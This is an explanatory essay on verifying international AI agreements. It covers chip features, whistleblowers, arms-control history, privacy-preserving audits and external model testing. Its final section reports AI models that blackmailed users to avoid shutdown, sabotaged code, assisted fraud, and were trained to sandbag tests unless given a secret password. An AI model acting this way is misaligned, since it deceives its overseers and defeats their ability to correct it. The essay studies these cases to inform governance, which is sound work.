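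Features built into the chips would give the clearest view, because verifiers using any other layer have to infer from outside what the chips did. But these features have a poor security record. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security component that had a high security certification. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 across its own versions of two such technologies and those of its competitor AMD. Engineers usually cannot repair a hardware flaw after manufacture. Replacing four million chips, about as many data-centre processors as Nvidia shipped in 2023, would cost $120 billion at $30,000 each. One side may also have designed or made the chips that the other side has to trust.

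Taps and sensors avoid some of this because engineers can design them for security rather than speed, and both sides can inspect the design. Neither can find an undeclared data centre. To find one, the verifier would have to track chips from the factory to their destruction, or use chips that stop working without regular permission. If one state controlled those permissions, it could use them as a weapon, so Baker and colleagues would consider requiring several parties to approve any shutdown.

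### People as evidence

Whistleblower programmes, interviews and intelligence all rely on the fact that many people rarely keep a secret well. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, not counting Microsoft's staff, and Google listed 1,254 for its Gemini models. A hidden data centre would also involve builders, guards, accountants and suppliers.

A hostile state could watch its employees and block their messages, so ordinary encrypted email might not protect a whistleblower. Baker and colleagues propose that the inspected party regularly send all relevant employees to an office that the verifier has secured. Every visit would last the same time, so that a long visit would not expose a whistleblower. On a supervised computer, employees could read what their employer had declared about their own work and tell the verifier whether it was true. The verifier would not see the declaration, and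 both sides would agree beforehand on what employees may reveal. Rewards could help, as they do in finance, where the US Securities and Exchange Commission gives whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the fines their tips lead to. Governments could also offer asylum.

Interviews can work even when nobody intends to reveal anything, because a group that has agreed on a lie may struggle to keep its details consistent. Better lie detectors would make interviews more reliable, but Baker and colleagues do not recommend developing them because governments could abuse them. Intelligence agencies can look for evidence without the other side's consent. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies.

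Scher and Thiergart think that whistleblower programmes and interviews are likely to be effective. Baker and colleagues call their effectiveness unclear, since a state could confine the secret to a small, loyal and closely watched team. Baker and colleagues' caution seems right for a hostile state, because the precedents in finance come from companies that could not choose and watch their employees as a security service can.

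A violation is more likely to be reported when more people know about it. If 300 people know and each has a 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is about 95%. If only 20 people know, it is 18%. Automation is reducing the number of people who would know, since AI now does much of the work that once needed hundreds of engineers. Managers, construction workers and maintenance staff would remain. Baker and colleagues also suggest that states could require the AI systems that replace human engineers to refuse to help with violations and to report them. A cheat would then need people to train this behaviour out of the systems, and those people could report the violation.

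### The arithmetic of redundancy

Layers that fail independently are far stronger together than any one of them. If each of the six misses a given violation 30% of the time, the chance that all six miss it is

0.3^6 ≈ 0.0007,

which is about 0.07%, or one in 1,400. A verifier could reach this figure without a single excellent check.

A shared weakness destroys it. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the cheat has found a way past all six layers at once, perhaps by having a few trusted people run old, untracked chips at a secret site. The chance of a miss is then

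0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0007 ≈ 5.1%,

about 70 times as high. Improving the individual layers would barely reduce it, because nearly all of it comes from the shared weakness.

Chip features, taps and sensors share a foreseeable weakness. They all rely on secure hardware and software, and Baker and colleagues expect cheats to be able to get around all of them until research advances. If a cheat can do so every time, only whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence remain, and together they miss 0.3^3, or 2.7%, of violations. A small, loyal team might defeat all three of these together as well, which would return the chance of a miss to 30%, as if the verifier had only one layer.

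Layers can also strengthen one another. A state that secretly alters a chip's design needs engineers to make the change and managers to approve it, and any of them might tell the verifier. A state that hides a data centre underwater to escape satellites may have to hire one of the few companies that know how to build there, and the company's staff might also report it.

However, more layers mean more false alarms. If each layer wrongly signals a violation 5% of the time, an honest state sets off at least one alarm in about 26% of checks. Verifiers therefore need responses that fall short of an accusation. Baker and colleagues suggest first asking for an explanation, then investigating further or demanding closer checks, with temporary shutdowns and partial penalties for more serious cases.

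### Whether a strict standard leaves nothing in place

Critics can object that insisting on checks of this quality means going years with no checks at all, though Baker and colleagues' findings partly address this. Whistleblower programmes and interviews need no new technology and could provide some assurance with little preparation, and states already have intelligence agencies. Scher and Thiergart would add inspectors, who could start work almost at once. An agreement could start with these measures and keep any chips that nobody can yet check switched off, as the MIRI draft proposes.

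The answer is only partial because the measures that are ready do not clearly meet the strict standard. A programme that might fail against a small, loyal team cannot be relied on to withstand a determined cheat. Someone who holds the strict view can consistently support starting such programmes now, but should not advise a government to give up a decisive advantage in reliance on them. The practical dispute with people who favour imperfect checks is therefore less about whether to start than about how much to rely on the early results. Brundage and colleagues similarly reserve treaties for AAL-4, their highest level of assurance.

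The technical layers will meet the standard only if capable people attack them and fail. Some of this work has begun. Amodo, a hardware firm that would benefit from demand for such equipment, is building a pilot system that re-runs recorded computations. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* also reports that the start-up Lucid Computing is testing verification equipment on racks of H100 servers. A government-funded team of attackers has authority over the test plan and publishes the results, including failures. Amodo itself recommends combining such equipment with intelligence, whistleblowers and audits.

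Until the equipment is ready, strict checking depends heavily on giving human inspectors access. Under the MIRI draft, a developer planning a training run of more than 10^22 operations would have to give the coalition's technical staff supervised access to all its code and data. These inspectors could not take any data away, but they could remember what they had read.

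## The case that closer checking costs too much

Sceptics of closer checking worry about what inspectors would learn. They argue that the access needed to catch a cheat can harm an honest party more than the agreement helps it, so honest parties refuse closer checking. Sceptics can hold this view and still believe that AI is dangerous and that companies lie.

Political scientists developed this argument for weapons. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) think states rarely let inspectors go wherever they like because inspectors see more than the weapons they came to count. Rivals could save money by negotiating the outcome that an arms race would bring about anyway. The usual explanation for why they don't is that each side fears the other will cheat in secret, but a state can remove that fear by allowing unrestricted inspections.

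### Two limits on openness

Let p be the chance that the verifier detects a violation, which rises as the inspected party opens up. In a simplified version of Coe and Vaynman's model, an agreement has to satisfy two inequalities:

p ≥ G ÷ (G + L) (transparency)

E(p) ≤ V (security)

The transparency condition is the same as the earlier test for deterrence, where G is the cheat's gain and L is its loss if caught. In the security condition, E(p) is the verifier's potential gain from using what it has learned against the inspected party, and V is its gain from keeping the agreement. Deeper inspection reveals more, so E rises with p. If E exceeds V, the verifier has a reason to break the agreement, and an inspected party that foresees this will keep the inspectors out.

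Suppose that G is 6, L is 4, V is 10 and E is 12p. To deter violations, inspectors must catch at least 60% of them. For security, 12p must be no more than 10, so p can be at most 83%. Any inspection scheme that catches between 60% and 83% of violations would suit both sides.

Now suppose that the AI machines are next to military computers, so that the same inspections reveal about twice as much and E is 25p. The inspected party can safely allow only 40%, while deterrence still requires 60%. No level of inspection meets both limits, although both sides would still gain from the agreement.

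The range can also vanish when the prize grows. If E returns to 12p and G rises to 36, inspectors have to catch 90% of violations, but the inspected party still can't safely go above 83%. This is a problem for people who want checks that withstand a determined cheat, because the large prize that makes such checks necessary also pushes the required openness beyond the safe limit.

The model also implies that if inspections revealed only whether the inspected party had complied, the two sides could always reach an agreement, however strong the temptation to cheat. This is why designs that disclose only that result are attractive.

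### What happened in earlier arms talks

In Coe and Vaynman's most striking case, Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but went on obstructing inspectors. Coe and Vaynman argue that Saddam Hussein did this because he feared for his life. His palaces were big enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them. The office that had concealed the weapons programmes also ran his personal security. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign of guilt, and the United States invaded in 2003.

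Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections of its forces partly to hide how low its stocks were, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard". Britain and other powers did agree to limit battleships, which took years to build and were easy for spies to count.

In the early 1980s the United States proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections of Soviet and American missile sites, then decided it could not accept such inspections itself. The two sides reached a treaty in 1987 after narrowing the inspections. At one factory, for example, a sensor would show whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing the design of permitted missiles.

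Coe and Vaynman calculate that arms races in these three settings account for about 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. That shows the trade-off arose in important cases, but not that it caused all the spending. Nobody can test their claim that the Iraq war would not have happened without the trade-off. In a 2026 book, Vaynman gives domestic politics a larger role, arguing that a change of leader or unrest at home can lead rivals who expect deception to accept intensive verification.

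Baker and colleagues note that a verifier could presume that an uncooperative party is hiding a violation, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation. This presumption discourages stalling, but it was wrong in Iraq. An AI company that won't show its model to outsiders may also have an innocent reason, or may be citing one to hide a violation. Readers of METR's redacted October 2026 assessment of Anthropic could not judge how much of the secrecy was necessary.

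### When a weapon looks like a product

The trade-off is worse for some technologies than for others. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, attribute the difference partly to how easily an observer can tell military uses from civilian ones, since inspectors have to look more closely when the two look alike. The other factor is how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology. If they use it everywhere, a close look reveals secrets unrelated to the agreement.

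| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military and civilian uses look different** | Few obstacles (long-range missiles since 1970) | States avoid inspections or keep them narrow (warships, aircraft) |
| **Military and civilian uses look alike** | Intrusive inspections are necessary but tolerable (nuclear technology) | A "dead zone" in which agreements fail (drones, cyber weapons, space technology since 1970) |

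The United States and the Soviet Union tried three times between 1978 and 1989 to limit anti-satellite weapons. A spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. Soviet negotiators wanted the Space Shuttle on the list of banned weapons, and the Americans, who considered it civilian, struggled to find a way to prove it was harmless. Inspections might have settled the matter, but the Reagan administration told Congress in 1984 that the information disclosed by inspections could create an unacceptable risk.

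Nuclear plants also have military uses, since the same equipment can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb. States accepted nuclear inspectors because inspecting a reactor reveals little about their tanks or aircraft.

Vaynman and Volpe place AI in the dead zone because military and civilian systems may differ only in their code, and both armies and companies are likely to use AI in a great many products. They suggest that states should try to regulate how they use such technologies instead of which ones they possess, because others can observe the effects of use from outside. They concede that states could then respond only after the damage was done, which would be little use against an AI system that had already escaped control.

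Their forecast goes beyond their evidence. Only five of the 24 technologies they studied ever fell into the dead zone. They also left out technologies that merely improve other weapons, since states gain little from limiting those, yet they describe AI as one of them. Supporters of an AI treaty would reply that the gains from restraining AI are large, and the historical record offers little evidence about technologies of that kind.

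A rule can also avoid the need to tell military from civilian uses. A limit on the size of training runs applies equally to a hospital's model and an army's. Similarly, Coe and Vaynman mention in a footnote that the great powers could have banned all mechanised vehicles, including civilian ones, which would have been easy to check but might have cost their economies too much. Scher and colleagues accept this kind of cost for AI in their draft treaty.

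*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) instead recommends limiting computing only for military AI. It argues that limits on general-purpose models are contentious because they may harm innovation, privacy and economic competitiveness and shift the distribution of power. Military-only limits would spare civilians, but verifiers would again have to decide which systems are military, and Vaynman and Volpe's objection applies most strongly to that decision.

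### What each kind of access exposes

Even supporters of verification admit that it is intrusive today. An essay published by IFP, an American think tank, calls for a three-year programme costing about $30 million to build privacy-preserving checks into AI hardware. Until such hardware exists, the essay argues, policymakers must either go without oversight and risk misuse or accept intrusive oversight and sacrifice privacy.

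Some checks may remain intrusive even with the new hardware. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), which proposes such hardware, concludes that it would be very difficult to preserve privacy while confirming that nobody has trained a model to do badly on purpose in safety tests.

The losses depend on what the verifier sees, and many of them fall on people other than the inspected party.

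| What the verifier examines | What may leak | Who bears the loss |
|---|---|---|
| The model's answers to test questions | The questions; dangerous knowledge in the questions or answers | The verifier, whose test loses its value; the public, if the knowledge helps someone build a weapon |
| Documents, code and staff | Trade secrets; unreleased products; private messages | The developer; employees |
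| Records of use | Conversations and uploaded files | Users, their employers and the people they write about |
| Training data | Personal details; licensed material; the developer's choice of data | The people in the data; the owners of the material; the developer |
| Model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) | A working copy of the model | The developer; the public, if a thief removes the safeguards |
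| Data centres | Location and capacity; other customers' work; military or intelligence work | The owner; other customers; the host state |

A treaty could require most of these at once. Under Baker and colleagues' scheme, developers would declare their models' weights, training data, usage data and code, but only through technology meant to keep them secret. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) describe inspections of developers that include interviews, audits of documents and training records, and possibly code reviews. They warn that states may see on-site inspections as a threat to privacy and sovereignty.

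Some of these losses are much harder to repair than others. If test questions leak, the verifier can write new ones, but a developer can't recall a stolen model. Since a thief can run a stolen copy without filters, a leak from a safety inspection could spread the danger that the inspection was meant to limit.

Access often exposes people who had no part in negotiating it. A developer and an auditor can agree to share a million conversations without asking anyone who took part in them. Employees may also have little say over whether outsiders read their messages. If this makes them write less frankly about safety problems, the verifier will lose some of its best evidence.

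The UN Scientific Advisory Board thinks the trade-off between verification and protecting state secrets is greatest when basic facts, such as a data centre's location or capacity, could reveal other strategic information. Baker and colleagues are less worried about locations. They accept that an enemy could use a list of data centres to choose targets, but point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were.

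Military work inside a data centre is harder to protect. Scher and Thiergart recommend building AI data centres apart from other data centres and from sensitive military sites, so that inspectors see less that is outside their remit. In the numerical example, this would lower E from 25p towards 12p and could reopen the range. Separation works only if states do not do forbidden AI work at the military sites. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that rivals may be unable to gather intelligence inside those sites, and they would rely partly on whistleblowers there.

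### Inspection as surveillance and as power

Other critics fear that governments would misuse a verification system even if it leaked nothing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) collects warnings that oppressive officials could misuse a register of who owns AI chips, that central control of computing could entrench existing inequalities of power, and that countries with few chips would have little influence over the rules. Some governments already worry about American dominance. The paper also finds that every privacy-preserving method weakens verification somewhat, and that "perfect privacy and perfect verification are fundamentally in tension".

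Verification can also concentrate information and control by design. The treaty body that Scher and colleagues propose would gather intelligence from all the parties, so it would be an obvious target for spies, as the inspection teams in Iraq were. Scher and Thiergart think the most promising way to verify a rule that covers every use of a model is to keep all copies at a few monitored sites. That would make the model easier to watch, but it would also give fewer people control of it.

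The chip industry's best-known objection in 2026 was technical. The Chip Security Act, a US bill against smuggling, would require a way to verify where exported AI chips are. The Semiconductor Industry Association called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia staff told him the company could do the tracking. Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. If Foster is right, companies may overstate the difficulty of checks they dislike, and their objections about secrecy deserve the same scrutiny.

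The bill would let officials choose "periodic" on-site audits as the method of checking. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that owners could move incriminating equipment before the auditors arrived, and wants random or short-notice visits instead. Such visits would catch more smugglers, but would also disrupt honest owners more.

Limiting checks to large-scale computing could protect small users. Baker and colleagues suggest that raising their threshold from thousands of AI chips to hundreds of thousands might be practical. They see the exemption for users below the threshold partly as a strength, because it limits government overreach.

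This protection may weaken with time. If the computing needed for a given ability keeps falling by two-thirds each year, an estimate Scher and colleagues cite, a training run that needs 9,000 chips today would need 1,000 in two years and about 110 in four. Verifiers would then have to watch much smaller users or no longer be able to track that ability. Baker and colleagues would keep the checks on the most advanced systems and use the time before others catch up to prepare defences. This would spare small users only if the defences were ready in time.

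Monitoring equipment, such as a power meter or a network tap, could also contain a hidden function for spying or sabotage. Baker and colleagues suggest that all parties use the same simple, published designs. The inspected party could oversee the devices' manufacture, scan them and take a random sample apart. It could also keep them off the internet and limit what they send out. Baker and colleagues admit that these precautions would be challenging, and a precise system might need millions of devices.

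The danger of abuse is greatest when a check can also stop a computation. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes devices that could automatically block the training of particularly risky models above a low computing limit. Whoever sets the rules for such devices decides what everyone else may train. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement. If approval must be unanimous, a suspect with a vote can veto its own punishment, but if a majority is enough, a group of rivals can shut down an innocent party.

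Baker and colleagues also describe a milder arrangement for chips that need regular permission to keep working. The inspected state would issue the permissions from its own machines, and the verifier would see each one but could not refuse it. Permission requests from a hidden data centre would reveal its existence, and no foreign government could switch the chips off.

These arrangements protect states from one another, but they do much less to protect a user whose conversations all the governments involved would like to read. Users would need a separate rule limiting what the verifier may search for, how long it may keep what it finds and whom it may tell.

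## The case for checks that disclose only the answer

Many engineers agree with the sceptics that closer checking exposes too much today, but they blame the current tools and want to build inspections that show only whether each side has complied. Coe and Vaynman's model is consistent with this view, since it implies that rivals could always reach an agreement with such inspections.

*Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) calls this aim "structured transparency". A system has it to the extent that it enforces rules, set in advance, about who can learn what, when they can learn it and what they can do with it. Secret ballots are an old example, because the public learns the count but not how anyone voted. A bomb-sniffing dog can also show that a bag is safe without revealing what the passenger packed.

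Ordinary ways of sharing information rarely disclose only the answer. Whoever receives a copy of a file can use it for anything. Useful facts also tend to come with others. A driver's licence shown to a doorman as proof of age also reveals the holder's address, and a date of birth cut out of the card would not be convincing evidence. An independent inspector could look at everything and report only the relevant fact, but someone would then have to oversee the inspector.

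### One audit, five guarantees

Suppose a developer claims that its model cannot help an amateur make a nerve agent. A government institute has 500 secret test questions, and the two sides agree that the model passes if it answers fewer than 50 correctly. The developer does not want to hand over the model, and the institute does not want to hand over the questions, because they contain dangerous knowledge and the developer could use them to train the model to fail the test. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) calls this a mutual privacy problem, because each side needs something that the other wants to hide.

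Trask and colleagues divide structured transparency into five guarantees, and *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (2023) applies them to AI. The table shows what each guarantee would mean for the nerve-agent audit.

| Guarantee | General meaning | In this audit |
|---|---|---|
| **Input privacy** | People can process information without seeing it | A sealed computer puts the questions to the model, and neither side sees the other's material |
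| **Output privacy** | Nobody can work backwards from the result to the inputs | Both sides receive "pass" or "fail", but not the model's answers or its score |
| **Input verification** | The inputs are what their owners say they are | The institute can confirm that this is the model customers use, and the developer that the questions are about nerve agents |
| **Output verification** | The processing happened as agreed | Both sides can confirm that the agreed program asked all 500 questions and marked them correctly |
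| **Flow governance** | Nobody can change the arrangement alone | Running another test, or releasing the score, needs both sides' approval |

Cryptography can reduce the conflict between privacy and verification. When the developer deploys the model, it can give the institute a cryptographic commitment to the model file, a short code like those in an audit trail. The sealed computer later checks that the file under test produces the same code. For output verification, both sides can read the marking program beforehand, and the computer can sign a statement that it ran that program.

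The institute's privacy gets less attention than the developer's. Bucknall and colleagues note that OpenAI's o3 model was tested only on a "semi-private" version of ARC-AGI, a reasoning test, not the fully secret one. Questions sent to a company's own servers may end up in its logs, and from there in its training data.

Flow governance can also protect people outside the negotiation. OpenMined's *Structured Transparency Continued*, written for a non-profit that develops privacy tools, explains how several parties can each hold a share of the key to some data. They can choose to give every holder a veto or let a set majority decide. If an audit covered users' conversations, a privacy group could hold one of the shares, though the tools do not ensure that anyone will offer it one. Trask and colleagues warn that a company could analyse its users under perfect encryption and still use the results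 to manipulate them.

### Why code and not people

The nerve-agent audit would be simpler if a trusted expert ran it in a locked room with the model and the questions, but Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, objects that people remember what they see. A program can be written to keep and send only the result, and both sides can inspect every byte of it, whereas nobody can inspect a person that way or wipe their memory afterwards. The expert would also need special tools. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Effective AI Governance Requires Verification* (2025) points out that an inspector in the same room as a computer can learn essentially nothing about what it is computing.

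In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) would still keep people in reserve for when the automated tests find something odd. Neutral assessors could examine the evidence at a sealed site and send out one bit for each judgement, perhaps by raising a flag that both sides can see from a distance. Afterwards the assessors might have to avoid working for governments and AI companies for some years. In an extreme case they might live and work for years in a place cut off from outside networks, though Harack and colleagues think this would be unworkable in most situations.

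Checks that rely on code can miss things an expert might notice, because a program reports only what its authors told it to look for. Someone can also read every byte of a program without understanding it, and reviewers have missed serious flaws in widely used software for years.

### Warheads behind a barrier

Arms-control specialists have worked on a similar problem since the 1990s. An inspector can tell whether an object is a real nuclear warhead by measuring radiation from it, but the measurements would reveal its design. The usual solution is an information barrier, in which a computer analyses the measurements without showing them to the inspector, then turns on a green light for a pass or a red light for a fail.

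An information barrier works only if both sides trust the equipment. The host needs to know that the device leaks nothing, and the inspector needs to know that it works and that its lights reflect real measurements. *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, 2012) calls the first assurance certification and the second authentication. Both become harder as the device gets more complicated. The host also usually keeps the device between inspections and could tamper with it then.

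Glaser and colleagues proposed never recording the secret. They borrowed the idea from zero-knowledge proofs, which Philippe, Barak and Glaser (2015) trace to work by Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff in the 1980s. In one example, Alice has two bags of marbles and wants to convince Bob that both hold the same number, without telling him the number.

1. Alice prepares ten pairs of buckets. She puts the same large, random number of marbles in both buckets of a pair, and picks a new number for each pair.
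2. Bob chooses nine pairs and counts the marbles, to check that the two buckets in each pair match.
3. Alice empties one bag into each bucket of the remaining pair.
4. Bob counts both buckets. If the totals match, so did the bags.

Bob might count 70,412 marbles in each bucket, but he does not know how many were there before, so he learns almost nothing about the bags from the total. If the bags differ, Alice has to rig one pair of buckets to hide the difference, and Bob will leave that pair uncounted only one time in ten. If they do the exercise three times, her chance of fooling him every time is one in a thousand.

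*A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (Nature, 2014) describes the warhead version. The host sends a beam of neutrons through the warhead onto an array of detectors, where the neutrons form bubbles. These bubbles alone would make an image of the warhead's interior, so before the inspection the host secretly loads the detectors with the negative of the expected image, putting many bubbles where the warhead blocks neutrons and few where it lets them through. If the warhead is genuine, the two add up to the same count everywhere, and the inspector sees only a uniform grey.

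A host could cheat by loading a different negative to match a fake warhead. To prevent this, the inspector decides at random which loaded array to use on the item under test and which on a reference warhead that both sides accept as real. Glaser and Goldston (2015) put the inspector's confidence at 50% after one round and 95% after five. A cheating host who has to guess correctly each time has a 0.5^5, or about 3%, chance of getting through five rounds.

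Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories, an American weapons laboratory, reviewed the scheme in *Zero Knowledge Protocol* (2015). They liked letting the inspector choose at the last minute, but found that the test shows only that the items are alike. Without a reference warhead that the inspector already trusts, all the items could be identical empty containers. A failed test also leaks information, because part of the negative shows through. Even a slight misalignment could cause this, and if the beam never came on, the inspector would see the entire negative. Small errors could also add up over many inspections and reveal part of the design.

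Cosmos' *Fake nuclear warheads exposed with neutron imaging* reports that researchers have since compared real objects in this way without revealing their structure. But the problems that Marleau and colleagues found have close equivalents in AI. A commitment can show that two model files are identical, but not that customers are using either of them. A test program that crashes halfway may print an error message containing information that a completed test would have hidden.

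### A jointly guarded data centre

Harack and colleagues extend these ideas to whole data centres. They assume that states will use AI for secret military and intelligence work, and that a treaty may have to cover it. Their design has four steps.

1. Both sides inspect the hardware in the inspected party's data centre, and sensors then watch for tampering.
2. While the data centre trains or runs a model, devices on its network compute cryptographic commitments to the data passing through and send them to the verifier. The inspected party keeps the data.
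3. The inspected party later sends the data, encrypted, to a second data centre that both sides have inspected and jointly guard, preferably in a neutral country. Computers there confirm that the data match the commitments.
4. The verifier's secret tests run on the data. Both sides learn the results, and nothing else leaves the building.

The network devices are appealing largely because they have one narrow job. Nobody can check the whole structure of an advanced AI chip without destroying it, and its makers guard the design closely. But rivals could build a simple device from older kinds of chip, which they could make together or test afterwards. Harack and colleagues think engineers might design, build and install such devices in as little as several months, whereas new features inside AI chips would take several years to reach a meaningful share of machines. Some recent chips already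 offer Confidential Computing, which could produce the commitments instead of the network devices, or alongside them as a second check.

Harack and colleagues conclude that states could verify rules for AI work in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. That forecast depends heavily on the jointly guarded data centre, whose feasibility they call a major crux. Builders could start on it now, but its security problems have no publicly known solution. The building would hold both sides' most sensitive material, and the host country could seize it, so each side might insist on the right to wipe or destroy the machines' memory at any time.

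The design also applies only to rules that a program can check, and it cannot by itself cover computing that relies on outside tools such as the internet, including much of the work that AI agents do. A model with internet access can bring in and send out data in ways the verifier may never be able to account for.

### Guarantees built into the hardware

Ammann and Dalrymple's three-year, $30 million plan, which IFP published as *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, would put the check beside the AI chip. They compare AI today to used cars before the odometer, when buyers had no good way to tell how far a car had travelled and were reluctant to buy.

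In their plan, a small "guarantee processor" would sit on the data path into and out of the AI chip. It could encrypt the data and sign statements about the chip's work, such as that a model had passed a particular evaluation, without revealing anything else. A sealed enclosure would surround both processors. If someone tried to open the enclosure, it would wipe the processors' secrets and disable the chip.

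Large models need thousands of chips, so the guarantee processors would also have to work together. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, by Ammann, Dalrymple and two colleagues, describes how they could combine their records into one statement, for example that a training run stayed below an agreed number of operations, without disclosing the actual number. Rivals would believe the statement only if the designs were public and every party was satisfied with the security of the supply chain.

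Harack and colleagues drew on an early version of this work, but they rely more on inspections and sensors around the machines than on sealed enclosures. Their caution seems justified for now, because *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes the sealed devices as conceptual, and the $30 million would pay only for a mature prototype. Ammann, Dalrymple and their colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but they expect early versions to be less secure and to handle only simpler rules.

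### How much a yes or no can reveal

A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information, so a verifier who receives 1,000 of them learns at most 1,000 bits. A model with a trillion parameters of 16 bits each holds

10^12 × 16 = 1.6 × 10^13 bits,

or 16 trillion. The answers could therefore reveal no more than one part in 16 billion of the model. At 1,000 answers a day, a verifier would need about 44 million years to copy it this way.

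A smaller secret is much easier to extract. Suppose the verifier may ask whether a training run used fewer than X operations, and may choose a new X each time. Each answer can halve the range of possible values, so ten answers narrow it about a thousandfold. The verifier soon learns a figure that the developer meant to hide. To prevent this, the two sides would have to fix X in advance or limit the number of questions.

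A single yes-or-no answer can reveal a secret. Harack and colleagues imagine a verifier whose hidden test asks whether a military AI model can recognise a particular camouflage pattern. If the answer is no, the verifier's army learns that it can use the pattern to hide its tanks from the model. Limiting the number of answers would not help, because the first one reveals the weakness.

The arithmetic also covers only the answers. If the inspected party may refuse a question, a refusal is a third possible reply, and 1,000 replies can then carry up to 1,585 bits. The time a test takes or the power it uses may reveal more. Harack and colleagues note that power readings taken from an AI chip 1,000 times a second can leak data even when the chip is using Confidential Computing. Designers can prevent some of these leaks, for example by releasing every result at a fixed time.

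### Trusting the device and the question

A digital claim is usually only as credible as every layer beneath it, from the building and chips to the operating system. Harack and colleagues advise assuming that any system has security flaws unless experts have scrutinised it intensely for years or decades. They also warn that a great power with unrestricted physical access can undermine any protection built into hardware. A sealed device therefore still needs guards, cameras and visits from inspectors. These bring back some of the intrusion the device was meant to avoid, though someone guarding the device learns much less than someone reading the data inside it.

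How much this matters depends on the secret. Harack thinks Confidential Computing is probably good enough for audits of commercial models. OpenMined, the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic have already demonstrated a small audit of this kind. Harack would not rely on it to keep state secrets from the United States or China.

Rivals can reduce how much they need to trust a device. APS's *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification* reports the argument that both sides should develop a simple instrument together, so that each can recognise it when it arrives. Harack and colleagues suggest installing three network devices, one each from the verifier, the inspected party and a third party, and raising an alarm whenever the devices' commitments disagree.

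It is harder for the developer to trust the question, because without reading the test it cannot be sure that the test isn't a search for secrets. Harack and colleagues would make the machinery public and hide only the test's contents, then run another program to check that the hidden test matches its declared purpose. Someone has to write that program too, and the other side has to trust it. Harack and colleagues suggest several ways to limit this regress but do not claim to have solved it. The inspected party could refuse any test it found suspicious, but the verifier might take the refusal as a sign of guilt, as American officials did with Iraq.

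A question asked in good faith can still get a misleading answer. For example, a developer might train a model to perform poorly unless the prompt contains a secret password, so that it passes a test for dangerous abilities. Inspecting the training code might reveal this, but that code may be the developer's most valuable secret, and every answer about it discloses a little more. The hardware also cannot detect how people will use a result. If a model finds a software flaw, its user may intend to repair it or exploit it.

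The most serious limit is that someone has to think of the question first. Bucknall and colleagues note that a tool that checks whether a dataset contains a given item could help find copyright violations, but would probably not be enough for an auditor who wants to find all the harmful material in it. The same limit applies to documents. If METR had received only a "pass" or "fail", it would have missed the gap in Anthropic's public statement about its research speed-up unless somebody had already suspected it.

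Checks that disclose only the answer suit rules that both sides can write down exactly, such as a limit on computing or a maximum score on an agreed test. To judge whether a company manages its risks well, auditors will still have to read its documents and question its staff, and the company will have to accept that they will remember some of what they learn.

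## Do outside tests show how a system will behave?

Outsiders can test a model through the same interface that customers use, without special hardware or company documents. These tests supply much of the evidence at AAL-1, the first and lowest assurance level, so the usefulness of that level depends largely on what the tests can show.

### What a test through the interface can establish

A test can show that a model is able to do something. If the model breaks into a practice computer without having seen the solution, it can break into that kind of computer, and nobody needs to see its internals to know this. A failure is much weaker evidence that the model lacks the ability, because the tester may have used a poor prompt, allowed too little time or left out a tool the model needed.

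In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks before the model's release, hoping to quickly set an upper limit on its abilities. The model solved some tasks that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests, and METR didn't have enough hard tasks ready to set the limit. METR still thought the model was probably unable to fully and reliably automate leading research projects lasting several weeks. It based this judgement on seeing the model misread subtle instructions and prioritise the wrong information, on trends in earlier models, and on a small amount of extra evidence from Anthropic.

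Tests of how a model tends to behave can also disprove a claim that it never does something harmful, but no number of clean runs can prove the claim. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes leading models that sabotaged code and assisted fraud while working as autonomous agents.

Bad results can also be hard to interpret. Testers often build elaborate scenarios to provoke misconduct, as in the 2025 experiments in which models blackmailed a user to avoid being shut down. Such tests show that the behaviour is possible, but give little evidence of how often a customer would encounter it. A model may also treat an implausible scenario as fiction and play along. Bad results are therefore most convincing when they show an ability, such as writing working attack code, because a model cannot fake an ability by playing along.

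### What deeper access adds

Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that black-box access was not enough for a rigorous audit. An auditor who can only send prompts has to guess which ones will cause trouble, whereas software with access to the model's gradients can search for them. Auditors with white-box access can also change the model's internal state directly, which may reveal failures that their prompts did not trigger. Documents about how the developer built the model help them decide where to look. Casper and colleagues based their argument on techniques that had worked in research, but did not measure how much better auditors do with deeper access.

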